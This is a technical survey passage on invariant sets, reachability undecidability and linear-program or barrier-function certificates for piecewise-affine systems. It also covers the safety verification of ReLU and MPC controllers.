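Every trajectory of a PWA system follows its transition graph, so one can treat the graph as a switching rule and forget the regions. The result is safe but may be much smaller. Doing this to the undisturbed example, with [0, 4] as the constraint at every node, gives

S^1 = [0, 4], S^2 = {1.5}, S^3 = [0, 4], S^4 = {3.5}.

R2 has an edge to itself, so the switching rule may apply 2x − 1.5 forever, even after the state has left R2. Only the fixed point 1.5 stays bounded when this happens. The certified sets cover R1, R3 and two single points, while the plain graph method also keeps all of R2.

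The stopping theorem does not cover this example either, because the rule in R2 doubles distances each time it applies. The constants c_i are also an obstacle because the theorem allows constant terms only as part of disturbance sets around zero. The method suits PWA systems whose rules are all linear around a common equilibrium and stable under every sequence the graph permits.

If any matrix may follow any other, the graph reduces to a single node with one loop per matrix. Wang and Axehill treated this case, called a linear difference inclusion, in September 2026. They prove that the maximal robust set is convex whenever the constraint set is. For PWA systems, the MPI set need not be convex even then. In the example, it has three pieces when the allowed states are [2.2, 3.4]. Wang and Axehill also prove that contraction stops if the matrices are exponentially stable under arbitrary switching,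 some iterate is bounded, and some closed robust invariant set lies inside the constraints with a positive margin.

In their two-dimensional test, the matrix can vary between four extreme matrices, both state components must stay between −1 and 1, and the disturbance is at most 0.025 in each component. The contraction stops after five iterations, and the maximal robust set covers 80.9% of the box. The standard iteration describes this set with 5,460 inequalities, of which only 24 are necessary. Unless redundant inequalities are removed, the total grows exponentially with the number of iterations.

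If any rule can apply at any time, a PWA system that relies on its regions for safety may have no non-empty invariant set. With the example's four rules, no non-empty subset of [0, 4] would be invariant, because repeatedly applying 2x − 1.5 drives every point except 1.5 out of the interval, and x/2 moves 1.5 to 0.75.

### Small cells and Morse graphs

Grid methods draw edges between small boxes, or cells, instead of linear regions. *Robust Data-Driven Invariant Sets for Nonlinear Systems* (Kiani and Lagoa, 2025) describes an earlier method that repeatedly subdivides such cells and provably converges from the outside to the largest robust control invariant set, but notes that this method needs an explicit model.

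The set that the deletion algorithm certifies depends on the cell size. If we divide [0, 4] into closed intervals of length 0.5 and draw an edge from each interval to every interval its image touches, the algorithm certifies [0, 3]. With intervals of length 0.25, it certifies [0, 3.25]. Each further halving of the interval length also halves the distance from the certified set's right endpoint to 3.5.

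The same graph shows where trajectories can recur. A Morse set is a strongly connected component that contains at least one edge, and the Morse graph shows which Morse sets can reach which others. With cells of length 0.5, all the cells from 1 to 3 form one Morse set, so the graph does not separate the repelling point 1.5 from the attracting point 7/3. With length 0.25, the cells from 2 to 2.75 form their own Morse set with no edges leading out, which shows that they contain the attractor. Some Morse sets contain no recurrence. For example, the cell [0.5, 1] has an edge to itself only because its image, [0.25, 0.5], touches it at 0.5.

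In *Topological Dynamics via Learned Hybrid Systems*, Rivas, Kalies and colleagues (2025) apply this analysis to continuous-time models learned from data. To learn a model, they alternate between assigning data points to modes and fitting an equation to each mode. They then follow the learned equations from the corners of each cell for a fixed time τ, draw a box around the end points, and add an edge to every cell that meets the box. A cell belongs to the region of attraction of a Morse set if, after some number of steps, all its possible successors lie among the cells reachable from that set.

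They tested two planar systems, each with 50 trajectories, τ = 1 and a grid of 128 by 128 cells. One is a genetic toggle switch with two stable equilibria, and the other is a piecewise version of the van der Pol oscillator, with a stable periodic trajectory around an unstable equilibrium. They compared the results with those for the true equations, measuring overlap as the area of the intersection divided by the area of the union:

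| Method | Toggle: Morse sets | Toggle: overlap of the two regions of attraction | Van der Pol: Morse sets | Van der Pol: overlap of the region of attraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | 9 | 1, 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Learned switching model | 9 | 0.980, 0.996 | 4 | 1.000 |
| Gaussian process | 19 | 0.385, 0.552 | 2 | 0.973 |
| Lipschitz bound | 9 | 1.000, 1.000 | 1 | 0.964 |

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that assumes smoothness, so it does poorly on the toggle switch, where the velocity jumps between modes. The Lipschitz method uses the true equations but enlarges each image according to a single bound on how fast distances can grow. For the oscillator, this bound is so large that the method merges the unstable equilibrium into one large Morse set.

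### What an outer approximation guarantees

A cell graph is an outer approximation if the image of every cell lies in the interior of the union of its successor cells. If a set of cells in such a graph has no edges leading out, the map sends the set into its own interior. The set is therefore invariant, and it stays invariant under sufficiently small changes to the map. This is why the closed cells of length 0.5 certify only [0, 3]. Half-open cells would certify [0, 3.5), but a slight shift of the repelling point 3.5 could make that set no longer invariant.

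For the time-τ map of a continuous system, the guarantee covers only the times 0, τ, 2τ and so on. A trajectory may leave the set between samples and return by the next one, so a safety proof must also account for the states visited in between.

The guarantee also requires each box to contain the image of its cell. The images of the cell's corners are enough to ensure this when one affine rule applies to the whole cell, but may not be when a switching boundary crosses it. In the example map, the ends of the cell [1.9, 2.1] move to 2.3 and 2.45, but the point 2 moves to 2.5, outside the interval between them. Shrinking the cells reduces this error only in proportion to their size, so an edge can be missing at any resolution, although Rivas and colleagues state that the boxes work on a fine enough grid. For a discrete-time PWA map, cutting the cells along the region boundaries solves the problem.

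A learned model adds another source of error. Rivas and colleagues prove that enlarging every box by δ gives an outer approximation of the true system if the learned and true time-τ maps differ by at most δ, where δ is known and smaller than half the grid's cell diameter. Their experiments measure agreement with the true equations but don't establish such a δ. We can't tell from an overlap of 0.98 whether the remaining error wrongly includes states that go elsewhere.

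Rivas and colleagues also use the Conley index, a topological quantity computed from the cells, because a Morse set alone does not prove that anything recurs inside it. The index shows that the toggle switch's two attracting Morse sets contain fixed points and that the oscillator's attracting set contains a periodic trajectory.

Their experiments cover only two dimensions, where the grid has 16,384 cells. At the same resolution, six dimensions would require about 4.4 trillion.

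## What no algorithm can decide about piecewise-affine systems

No method can settle every state of every PWA system, although finer grids, longer histories and well-placed cuts can all certify more states. A yes-or-no problem is undecidable if no algorithm stops with the correct answer on every instance. The basic undecidable problem for PWA systems is reachability, which is to decide, given a map f with rational coefficients, a rational starting state s and a rational target t, whether f^n(s) = t for some n. Koiran, Cosnard and Garzon (1994), in *Computability with low-dimensional dynamical systems*, proved that two-dimensional PWA maps can carry out any computation, which makes reachability undecidable.

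### A tape in the digits and instructions in the regions

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer. It has finitely many states and an endless tape of symbols, which it reads one at a time. The current state and symbol determine what the machine writes in place of that symbol, whether it moves one square left or right or stays put, and which state it enters next. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every machine and every initial tape, whether the machine eventually halts.

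*The stability of saturated linear dynamical systems is undecidable* (Blondel, Bournez and colleagues, 1999) encodes each configuration of a Turing machine as a point in the plane. Suppose the tape contains only the symbols 0 and 1. The scanned symbol and everything to its right become the base-four digits of a number x1, with 0 written as 0 and 1 written as 2. The symbols to the left, starting with the nearest, become the digits of x2 in the same way. If the machine has m internal states, numbered 0, …, m−1, a configuration in state q corresponds to the point ((q + x1)/m, x2).

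The internal state, the scanned symbol and its left neighbour determine a box that contains the point. The same instruction applies throughout a box, and it acts as an affine map. For example, let the tape read 1, 0, 1, 1 from the scanned square onwards, with a single 1 to the left and zeros everywhere else. If the instruction replaces the scanned 1 by 0 and moves one square to the right, then in base four

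x1 = 0.2022 becomes 4·x1 − 2 = 0.022, and x2 = 0.2 becomes x2/4 = 0.02.

Multiplying by four shifts the digits of x1, and subtracting 2 removes the old symbol. Dividing by four makes room in x2 for the new symbol, which is 0 here. The tape is unlimited, but there are only 4m boxes, so the map needs finitely many regions. The encoding never uses the digits 1 and 3, which leaves gaps between the boxes. A continuous PWA map can therefore apply the correct rule on every box.

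The trajectory now simulates the machine step by step. If the machine erases its tape before halting, the trajectory reaches a single known point t exactly when the machine halts, so an algorithm that decides reachability would solve the halting problem.

### The consequence for invariant sets

Let 0 be the number of the halting state. The first coordinate of an encoded configuration is then below 1/m if the machine has halted, and at least 1/m otherwise. Let the set X of allowed states be the box [1/m, 1] × [0, 1]. A trajectory that starts at an encoded configuration leaves X if and only if the machine halts, so the starting state belongs to the MPI set if and only if the machine runs forever. Therefore, no algorithm can decide, for every rational PWA system and every rational starting state, whether the state lies in the MPI set. Even for one particular map and X, no algorithm can decide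 this for every rational starting state, because a universal machine can run any program written on its tape.

The difficulty is only in proving that a state is safe. If its trajectory leaves X, a simulation with exact fractions will eventually find the step at which it does. If the trajectory stays in X forever, the simulation never ends and never proves that it will stay.

Deciding whether the MPI set is empty is also impossible in general. Blondel and colleagues use Hooper's 1966 theorem that no algorithm can decide whether a machine halts from every configuration, including those with infinitely many non-zero symbols on the tape. If the allowed states are just the boxes of the non-halting internal states, the MPI set is empty exactly when the machine halts from every configuration.

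This also means that no algorithm can compute a bound on the number of contraction steps for every PWA system. If a machine halts from every configuration, it always halts within some fixed number of steps, so contraction reaches the empty set after finitely many iterations. An algorithm that could compute a bound on that number of iterations from the system's matrices could decide Hooper's problem by running contraction that many times and checking whether the set is empty. Athanasopoulos and colleagues proved a bound for stable switching systems that is known in advance, but it has no counterpart for PWA systems in general.

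### Finding an invariant set and checking one

An algorithm can always check in finite time whether a proposed set S is invariant if S is a finite union of rational polyhedra. For each polyhedron P in the union and each region R_i, the algorithm takes P ∩ R_i and removes all states whose successor lies in S. Each removal is a set difference between polyhedra, and linear programs determine whether anything remains. S is invariant if nothing remains for any pair of P and R_i. The check can take a long time when the union contains many polyhedra.

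To verify that the three intervals that made up the MPI set for the allowed states [2.2, 3.4] form an invariant set, it is enough to check that the first maps into itself and each of the others maps onto the one before it. This check does not depend on how the intervals were found.

Some systems have safe rational states that belong to no invariant finite union of rational polyhedra inside X. Otherwise, a program could decide membership in the MPI set, which is impossible. Given a rational state s, it would simulate the trajectory from s while listing all finite unions of rational polyhedra and checking whether each is invariant, lies in X and contains s. It would always stop, because either the trajectory would leave X or the program would find such a union.

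The same argument applies to any other kind of certificate that a program can list and check, such as polynomial barrier functions with rational coefficients, so every sound method must leave some safe states uncertified.

### States that are safe with a margin

The encoding stores the machine's tape in digits arbitrarily far after the radix point, so a tiny disturbance can change the computation. Real systems always have some noise, so it is unclear whether the hard cases matter for them.

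An ε-orbit is a sequence in which each state is within ε of the image under f of the state before it. Suppose that X is bounded, f is continuous and, for some ε > 0, no ε-orbit from s leaves X. Then a sufficiently fine grid is enough to prove that s is safe. Let L be the largest factor by which f stretches distances, and let δ be the diameter of the cells. If (L+1)δ ≤ ε, every path in the cell graph from the cell of s corresponds to an ε-orbit from s. No such path leads outside X, so the deletion algorithm keeps the cell of s.

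Simulating s while refining the grid therefore gives an answer for every state that escapes or is safe with a margin. The procedure may run forever only for safe states that arbitrarily small disturbances could push out of X. In the example on [0, 4], these are 3.5 and [0, 1.5], since trajectories from below 1.5 approach the edge at 0. The transition graph still certifies [0, 1), so a state without a margin is not necessarily hard to certify.

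Blanc (2026), in *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems*, studies the corresponding condition for reachability. A system is robust if every target that trajectories can reach under arbitrarily small disturbances is also reachable without any. Earlier work had shown that reachability is decidable for robust systems. It had also shown that memory polynomial in the input size is enough if the disturbances that leave the answer unchanged are not too small, and if f is easy to compute and does not stretch distances too much. Blanc proves that under these conditions the problem is as hard as any that polynomial memory can solve, so it can still take a very long time to solve.

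### Stability of saturated linear systems

A saturated linear system has the form x(k+1) = σ(Ax(k)), where σ clips each entry to the interval from −1 to 1. It is globally asymptotically stable if every trajectory converges to the origin and trajectories that start near the origin stay near it. Blondel and colleagues proved Sontag's conjecture that no algorithm can decide whether the system is globally asymptotically stable for every rational matrix A. Close to the origin σ clips nothing, so the eigenvalues of A determine local stability, and the difficulty comes from trajectories that start further away.

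Stability concerns all starting states, so the proof relies on Hooper's theorem rather than the ordinary halting problem. The construction adds a variable that can stay at 1 (or at −1, by symmetry) only while the other variables represent a running computation. If the machine halts, or if the state does not represent a valid configuration, this variable falls to 0 and forces all the others to 0. Every trajectory therefore reaches the origin if and only if the machine halts from every configuration. Each machine step takes several rounds of clipping. Further state variables store the intermediate results so that a single large matrix can perform one round per time step.

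An algorithm can confirm that a system is stable when it is. It first checks that all eigenvalues of A have magnitude below one. It then computes successive images of the cube [−1, 1]^n until one lies strictly inside the cube. From then on nothing is clipped, and the trajectories converge. If the system is not stable, this procedure may never end.

The results for general PWA maps depend on the dimension. Blondel, Bournez and colleagues (2000), in *Deciding stability and mortality of piecewise affine dynamical systems*, had already treated maps that may be discontinuous. The later paper on saturated systems gives this overview:

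| Global asymptotic stability | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWA maps, possibly discontinuous | open | undecidable | undecidable |
| Continuous PWA maps | decidable | open | undecidable |

Knowing an invariant set does not make stability decidable. The cube [−1, 1]^n is invariant for every saturated linear system. Löfberg (2026) points out in *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable* that stability of these systems remains undecidable when the cube is the entire state space.

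### Recurrent ReLU networks and MPC loops

Two ReLU neurons can clip a variable. The function relu(x) − relu(x−1) clips x to [0, 1], and relu(x+1) − relu(x−1) − 1 clips it to [−1, 1]. A saturated linear system with n variables is therefore a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 2n neurons that receives its own output as its next input. No algorithm can decide stability for all such recurrent networks.

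Membership in the MPI set is undecidable even for ReLU networks with two inputs and two outputs. Blondel and colleagues build their planar map by alternating affine functions and clipping, so a deep ReLU network can represent it exactly.

It also extends to feedback control. As Löfberg reports, Korda observed that stability is undecidable for linear plants with ReLU controllers. Löfberg proves the same for linear MPC, even when the controller looks only one step ahead. In the simplest construction the plant is x(k+1) = 2Ax(k) + u(k), and the controller must keep the next state z in the cube. It minimises ‖u‖² + ‖z‖². Since u = z − 2Ax, this cost equals

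‖z − 2Ax‖² + ‖z‖² = 2‖z − Ax‖² + 2‖Ax‖².

The best z is the point of the cube closest to Ax, which is σ(Ax), so the controlled plant is exactly the saturated linear system. A different construction needs only three state variables and six inputs.

These theorems rule out a single algorithm for all instances, but particular systems can still be proved stable. Korda's *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (2021), for example, verifies randomly generated stable loops with ReLU controllers by searching numerically for quadratic Lyapunov functions. A designer can also choose an MPC controller whose stability follows from its construction.

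### Classes that algorithms can solve

Some restrictions make the problems decidable:

- **A fixed number of steps.** *On The Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability* (2016) notes that deciding whether one point reaches another within a given time is P-complete, which places it among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. For a continuous map in one dimension, even the reachable sets stay simple. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) computes them exactly by cutting each interval at the map's breakpoints, mapping the pieces and merging them again. The image of an interval is an interval, so their number never grows.
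- **A single affine rule.** Kannan and Lipton showed in the 1980s that point-to-point reachability is decidable in every dimension. Other questions about a single rule are harder. *What's Decidable about Discrete Linear Dynamical Systems?* (2022) shows that some are decidable and others at least as hard as long-standing open problems.
- **Symmetric saturated systems.** If A is symmetric, Blondel and colleagues show that the system is stable exactly when all eigenvalues have magnitude below one.
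- **Bellman operators.** These PWA maps compute the best or worst probability of reaching a goal in a random process with choices. Varonka and Watanabe (2025), in *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators*, assume that the map has a unique fixed point to which all trajectories converge. Reachability is then decidable in two dimensions. It is also decidable in any dimension if the target is not the fixed point, or if every coordinate of the start lies on the same side of the target.

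Ghahremani, Kelmendi and Ouaknine (2023) prove in *Reachability in Injective Piecewise Affine Maps* that reachability is also decidable for one-dimensional maps if the transition graph's only cycles are edges from a region to itself, or if every region has exactly one outgoing edge. In the first case, a trajectory that leaves a region never returns, so we can check one region at a time. In each region, the formula for repeatedly applying its affine rule shows whether the trajectory hits the target or leaves. The running example on [0, 4] has a graph of this first kind, so the same steps decide whether any given rational state is safe.

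### The one-dimensional case

Whether reachability is decidable for all one-dimensional PWA maps is a long-standing open question, even for maps with two pieces. Ghahremani and colleagues solve it for two-piece maps that never send two states to the same successor. Potapov, Bournez and Kurganskyy's *Reachability Problems for One-Dimensional Piecewise Affine Maps* (2018) solves other special cases using p-adic norms, which measure how often a prime divides a number. One is the opposite extreme, where each of the two pieces maps onto the whole interval.

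Part of the difficulty is visible in the target discounted-sum problem. Given a finite set of integers as digits, a rational factor λ between 0 and 1 and a rational target t, it asks whether some infinite sequence of digits satisfies

d_0 + λd_1 + λ²d_2 + … = t.

Suppose the digits are 0 and 1, and λ is below 1/2. A sequence that starts with 0 has a sum below 1, and one that starts with 1 has a sum of at least 1, so t determines the first digit. The remaining digits must then have the sum (t − d_0)/λ. This gives a map with two pieces,

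f(t) = t/λ for t < 1, and f(t) = (t − 1)/λ for t ≥ 1,

with allowed states [0, 1/(1−λ)]. A suitable sequence exists if and only if t lies in the MPI set.

For λ = 1/3, simulation is enough to decide this. Each step multiplies by 3 and may subtract an integer, so the denominator of a fraction never grows. A trajectory that stays in the allowed interval can therefore take only finitely many values and must eventually repeat, as in 3/8, 9/8, 3/8. For λ = 2/5, each step multiplies by 5/2, so the denominator can double every time and a safe trajectory may never repeat.

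*The Target Discounted-Sum Problem* (2025) proves that an algorithm for one-dimensional reachability would also solve the discounted-sum problem, and describes the reachability problem as open even for two pieces. So do Varonka and Watanabe. Bertrand and Ghorpade's *The Stochastic Target Discounted-Sum Problem* (September 2026) solves a version with random digits but still describes the discounted-sum problem as open. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists no result on one-dimensional PWA reachability, but it covers only some of the AI-generated proofs that OpenAI released that October.

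## Linear programs and boundary checks over pairs of regions

No algorithm can settle every PWA system. One can still search for a particular kind of certificate, though the search may fail. A common choice is a function V that assigns a number to every state and never increases along trajectories. If V is above some threshold at every state that leaves the allowed set, trajectories that start below the threshold never reach those states. When V is affine on each region, one can search for it with a linear program, and the transition graph determines which constraints the program needs.

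### One affine piece per region

Let V(x) = F_i x + f_i on R_i, where the row vector F_i and the number f_i are unknown. For every edge from i to j, require

F_j (A_i x + c_i) + f_j ≤ F_i x + f_i for all x in R_i that move to R_j.

We also require V(x) ≥ 1 for every state that leaves the allowed set in one step. The states with V(x) < 1 then form a positive invariant set. If a state in region R_i has V(x) < 1, it stays in the allowed set, so its successor lies in some region R_j, and the condition for the edge from i to j keeps V below 1 at the successor. Pairs without an edge need no constraint.

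For a fixed x, the inequality is linear in the unknowns, but it has to hold for infinitely many x. If the states that move from R_i to R_j form a polytope, imposing the inequality at the vertices is enough, because both sides are affine in x and every other state is a weighted average of the vertices.

Farkas' lemma gives a version without vertices. Write the same states as Gx ≤ g, stacking the inequalities of the edge test. If there are any such states, the condition holds for all of them exactly when some row vector λ ≥ 0 satisfies

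λG = F_j A_i − F_i and λg ≤ f_i − f_j − F_j c_i.

These conditions are linear in F, f and λ together, so the multipliers become extra unknowns. In ten dimensions a box has 1,024 vertices but only 20 faces, so this version can be much smaller.

The program can always certify at least as much as the deletion algorithm on the same partition, because setting V = 0 on the regions that the algorithm keeps and V = 1 on those it deletes satisfies every constraint. In the running example on [0, 4], the program can certify no more than the algorithm. If V has slope a on R4, a step within R4 changes V by a(2x − 7), which changes sign at 3.5 unless a = 0, so V must be constant on R4. Some states of R4 leave [0, 4], so the constant is at least 1, and the certified set is [0, 3).

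A weaker condition is enough for invariance. For each edge, choose a factor μ ≥ 0 and require

1 − V(f(x)) ≥ μ (1 − V(x)).

If V(x) ≤ 1, the successor also has V ≤ 1, but V may now rise inside the set. States that leave must have V > 1. With μ = 2 for the edge from R4 to itself, the program can certify [0, 10/3]. With μ = 3, it can certify the whole MPI set, [0, 3.5], using V = 0 on the first three regions and V = x − 2.5 on R4. The factors must be fixed in advance because, if μ were unknown, the constraints would multiply it by the unknown coefficients of V, so the program would no longer be linear.

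### Fictitious dynamics outside the domain

A Lyapunov function V can also prove convergence. With the equilibrium at the origin, V must be at least a positive multiple of |x| and must strictly decrease along trajectories. The usual methods assume an invariant domain, because otherwise V may be undefined at some successor states. *Stability and Invariance Analysis of Uncertain PWA Systems Based on Linear Programming* (Trimboli, Rubagotti and Bemporad, 2011) removes this assumption by defining artificial dynamics outside the domain X.

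They enclose X and all its successors in a box and assign the dynamics x(k+1) = ρx(k), with ρ between 0 and 1, to every state in the box outside X. The box is then invariant, and they use a linear program to search for a function V on the whole box that satisfies V(x(k+1)) ≤ λV(x(k)) for a fixed λ < 1. Let m be the infimum of V outside X. The states in X with V < m form an invariant set of the original system, because V stays below m along their trajectories and the added dynamics therefore never apply.

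The matrices and constants in each region may vary within a polytope. For a given V, the decrease condition is linear in them, so the program only needs to include the condition at the polytope's vertices. If any state in R_i can move to R_j, Trimboli and colleagues impose the condition at every vertex of R_i, including those that do not move to R_j. This avoids computing the exact set of states that make each transition, but it rules out some suitable functions V. They tested the method on a plant with two state variables and two modes under an explicit MPC controller. The program had 76 unknowns and 691 constraints, and took 0.87 seconds to solve.

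Rubagotti, Zaccarian and Bemporad (2015), in *A Lyapunov Method for Stability Analysis of Piecewise-Affine Systems Over Non-Invariant Domains*, objected that the invented rule can prevent convergence. Their example has domain [−1, 2] and the rules −0.5x on [−1, 0], −0.3x on [0, 1] and 3x on [1, 2]. Trajectories that start strictly between −1 and 1 converge to 0. With the added rule 0.5x on [2, 6], a state starting at 1.5 moves to 4.5, 2.25, 1.125, 3.375 and so on. It triples whenever it is below 2 and halves whenever it is above, so it never falls below 1. Rubagotti and colleagues call this a limit cycle, although the state never repeats, since no power of 3 is a power of 2. No decreasing V exists for the extended system, so the method certifies nothing. Using 0.1x instead would avoid the problem here, but in higher dimensions it is hard to tell which rule will work.

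### A Lyapunov function without the extension

Rubagotti and colleagues define V only on X. They require V to decrease strictly whenever the successor is in X, and to be at least 1 at states whose successor is outside X. The set {V < 1} is then invariant by the argument at the start of this section, and its trajectories converge exponentially to the origin because of the strict decrease. In the example above, V can be a small multiple of |x| on [−1, 1] and equal to 1 on [1, 2].

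They also prove that the new program has a solution whenever the old method would have worked with some invented rule. Dividing the old function by its infimum outside X and restricting it to X gives such a solution. V may jump between regions, and a state on a shared face may follow the rule of either region, so the method also covers discontinuous systems.

Their larger example is a double integrator, a standard model of a mass pushed by a force, under an MPC controller without a stability guarantee. The closed loop has 31 regions on the square where both state variables lie between −10 and 10. The program has no solution on these, so Rubagotti and colleagues split them along a grid into 148 regions. The program then has 594 unknowns and 3,108 constraints. Solving it takes 1.15 seconds, while computing the transition sets and the other preparations takes about 75 seconds. The older method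 found no solution for this system. The area of the certified set is close to that of the largest control invariant set, which is an upper bound.

The decrease condition applies to every state whose successor lies in X, including states outside the set that the program certifies. A second fixed point in X therefore makes the program infeasible, because V cannot decrease there. The running example has four fixed points, so the program is infeasible for it unless one first shrinks the domain. Rubagotti and colleagues estimate that a desktop computer can handle only five or six state variables, mainly because the number of regions typically grows with the dimension.

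### Quadratic pieces for programs

Linear programs find a piecewise-affine V whenever one exists on the given partition, but V may need many regions to approximate a rounded invariant set. Quadratic pieces can describe such sets with fewer regions. *Automatic Synthesis of Piecewise Linear Quadratic Invariants for Programs* (2014) uses them for control software in which a loop applies one of several affine updates, depending on if-statements. The aim is to prove that the program's variables stay bounded for all bounded inputs.

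Suppose the affine functions g_1, …, g_m are all non-negative on the states that move from cell i to cell j. It is enough to find numbers u_kl ≥ 0 such that

V_i(x) − V_j(A_i x + c_i) − Σ u_kl g_k(x) g_l(x) ≥ 0 for every x.

On the states that make the transition, the sum is non-negative, so V does not increase. The left-hand side is quadratic in x, so it is non-negative everywhere exactly when a certain matrix has no negative eigenvalues. The matrix entries are linear in the unknowns, so finding V is a semidefinite program, a convex problem with efficient solvers. Further constraints of the same kind ensure that the level set contains all initial states and is bounded.

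Unlike the Farkas conditions, this test is sufficient but not necessary, so the solver can miss a valid quadratic function. Out of 1,000 randomly generated systems with at most four cells and four state variables, the method proved about 300 bounded, in about 20 seconds each. Some of the generated systems were unstable, so an unknown number of the rest have no bounded invariant set. The solver's answers are also approximate. In the paper's worked example, a matrix that should have only non-negative entries contains some slightly negative ones, so a strict proof would need a further step to correct them.

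### Nagumo's condition at finitely many points

In continuous time, trajectories cannot jump between distant regions. Instead of comparing V at a state and at its successor, one can therefore require neighbouring pieces of V to agree on their shared face and check invariance on the boundary of the proposed set.

Let S be a closed set, and let dx/dt = f(x) have unique solutions. The tangent cone of S at a point x consists of the directions v for which the distance from x + tv to S, divided by t, comes arbitrarily close to zero as t shrinks to zero. Nagumo's condition, that f(x) lies in this cone at every boundary point x, holds if and only if S is positive invariant. For a polytope Cx ≤ d, the condition is that C_i f(x) ≤ 0 at every point x on face i, where C_i is the i-th row of C, so the velocity never points outwards.

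The boundaries of the linear regions divide each face into pieces. Because the velocity is PWA, C_i f(x) is affine on each piece, so its largest value occurs at a vertex of the piece. Checking these finitely many vertices is enough to check the whole face.

The corners of S alone are not enough. Consider the square where x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1, and let

dx1/dt = −x1 + 2 − 2|x2|.

On the face x1 = 1, the outward velocity is 1 − 2|x2|. It equals −1 at both corners, but +1 at the midpoint, where x2 = 0 and the affine rule changes. Trajectories leave the square there, and checking only the corners would miss them.

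### Neural controllers for linear plants

*Safety verification of Neural-Network-based controllers* (Jouret, Saoud and Olaru, 2023) applies this to a linear plant dx/dt = Ax + Bu whose input comes from a neural network with continuous PWA activations. The set to verify is a polytope, possibly with open polytopes removed to represent obstacles. The inequality reverses on an obstacle's faces because trajectories must not enter the obstacle.

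The algorithm splits the state space into linear regions one layer at a time. It discards any region that does not touch the boundary of the set, along with all its later subdivisions. The check at the vertices then determines whether the given set is invariant. If it is not, the algorithm does not look for a smaller invariant set.

Jouret and colleagues measured how the running time grows with the size of the network and the number of state variables. They tested width and depth with a mobile robot moving in a plane as the plant, and dimension with a chain of wagons joined by springs and dampers, which has two state variables per wagon.

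| Test | State variables | Hidden layers | Linear regions | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 2 | 2 of 16 neurons | 125 | 28 |
| Width | 2 | 2 of 256 neurons | 1,835 | 4,541 |
| Depth | 2 | 1 of 32 neurons | 122 | 31 |
| Depth | 2 | 8 of 32 neurons | 862 | 1,185 |
| Dimension | 2 | 2 of 8 neurons | 37 | 6 |
| Dimension | 4 | 2 of 8 neurons | 253 | 62 |
| Dimension | 6 | 2 of 8 neurons | 1,937 | 384 |
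| Dimension | 8 | 2 of 8 neurons | 8,120 | 1,629 |

In the dimension test, the time per region stays near 0.2 seconds, so almost all of the growth in total time comes from the number of regions. These networks have only 16 hidden neurons in total.

No controller can make the set in the dimension test invariant. The set requires each wagon's position to be between 0 and 1 and its speed to be at most its position, so a wagon at position 1 with speed 0.5 is in the set but about to leave it, whatever force the controller applies. The times still measure how long the check takes, but the test does not prove the wagons safe. Boxes and similar simple sets often fail in this way for mechanical systems, so one usually has to search for the shape of the set as well.

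### Searching for a PWA barrier function

Samanipour and Poonawala (2024), in *Invariant Set Estimation for Piecewise Affine Dynamical Systems*, search for this shape with a linear program. The unknown is a barrier function h that is affine on each cell of the partition, and the set to certify is {h ≥ 0}. They impose three conditions at the vertices of the cells:

- h is negative on the boundary of the domain, so the set lies inside it.
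- Neighbouring pieces of h agree at shared vertices, which makes h continuous.
- dh/dt + αh > 0 for a fixed number α > 0, where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes along trajectories.

On each cell, both h and dh/dt are affine in x, so the third condition holds on the whole cell if it holds at the vertices. Where h = 0, it implies dh/dt > 0, so trajectories there move inwards. Nagumo's condition has to hold only at these boundary points, but their location depends on h, which is unknown until the program is solved. The program therefore imposes the third condition on the entire domain.

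This excludes some systems. At an equilibrium dh/dt = 0, so h must be positive there, and every equilibrium in the domain must belong to the certified set. If an equilibrium is unsafe or lies on the edge of the domain, no such h exists, and one has to choose another domain.

Slack variables allow the program to violate the first condition with a penalty, so that it always returns a solution. The result is a valid certificate only if these slacks are zero. Other slacks penalise interior vertices where h is not positive, which encourages a large set. If the result is not a valid certificate, the algorithm splits the cells with non-zero slacks. It adds a vertex on the edge where the direction of the velocity changes most, divides the cell into simplices and solves the program again.

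Samanipour and Poonawala state that the result is the largest invariant set obtainable on the current partition. Their argument does not establish this, because the slacks measure how negative h is at the vertices rather than the size of the set. A larger set can still have a higher total slack if its h is more negative elsewhere.

### A different slope inside and outside

The choice of α affects the size of the set. Inside the set, where h is positive, a large α makes the condition easier to satisfy because it lets h fall quickly. Outside, where h is negative, the same α requires h to rise quickly. *Replacing K∞ Function with Leaky ReLU in Barrier Function Design* (Samanipour and Poonawala, 2025) therefore replaces αh with a leaky ReLU function of h, which has a large slope for positive h and a small slope for negative h.

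They prove that two slopes work as well as any increasing function through zero used in place of αh. The first proof does not account for functions such as the square root, which are infinitely steep at zero. The 2026 paper by Samanipour and Poonawala adds the missing condition on the slope at zero.

Using two slopes directly would make the constraint at each vertex depend on the sign of h there, which turns the linear program into a mixed-integer problem. Samanipour and Poonawala avoid this by solving the linear program several times with different values of α and taking the union of the resulting invariant sets. The maximum of the individual barrier functions describes this union and satisfies the two-slope condition, with the largest α inside the union and the smallest outside. For an inverted pendulum with limited torque, the union for α = 0.025, 0.05 and 0.06 was visibly larger than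 the set for any one of these values.

### Growing a certified set

Another way to determine the sign of h is to start from a set that is already certified. Samanipour and Poonawala (2025) enlarge such a set step by step in *SEROAISE*. At a boundary point where the velocity points strictly inwards, one can attach a thin simplex to the outside of the set and tilt its other faces so that trajectories can leave it only into the set. The enlarged set is still invariant. The proof excludes sliding, where discontinuous dynamics force a trajectory to run along the boundary between two regions.

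The algorithm uses this result to choose boundary vertices, and does not add the simplices themselves. In each round, a new linear program must keep all old interior vertices inside and move the chosen boundary vertices into the interior. It excludes vertices on the edge of the domain where the velocity points outward. These assignments determine which slope applies at each vertex, so the program stays linear. The outer slope shrinks from round to round. The theorem guarantees that a larger invariant set exists, but the current cells may not be able to represent it, so the algorithm may have to split them first.

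To show that the set is also part of the region of attraction, a final program searches for a PWA function V that strictly decreases everywhere in the set except at the origin. V does not have to be positive, because the set is already known to be invariant and bounded.

| System | State variables | Method | Cells at start | Cells at end | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | Barrier program (2024) | 34 | 680 | 10.3 |
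| MPC, double integrator | 2 | Barrier program (2024) | 26 | 136 | 1.21 |
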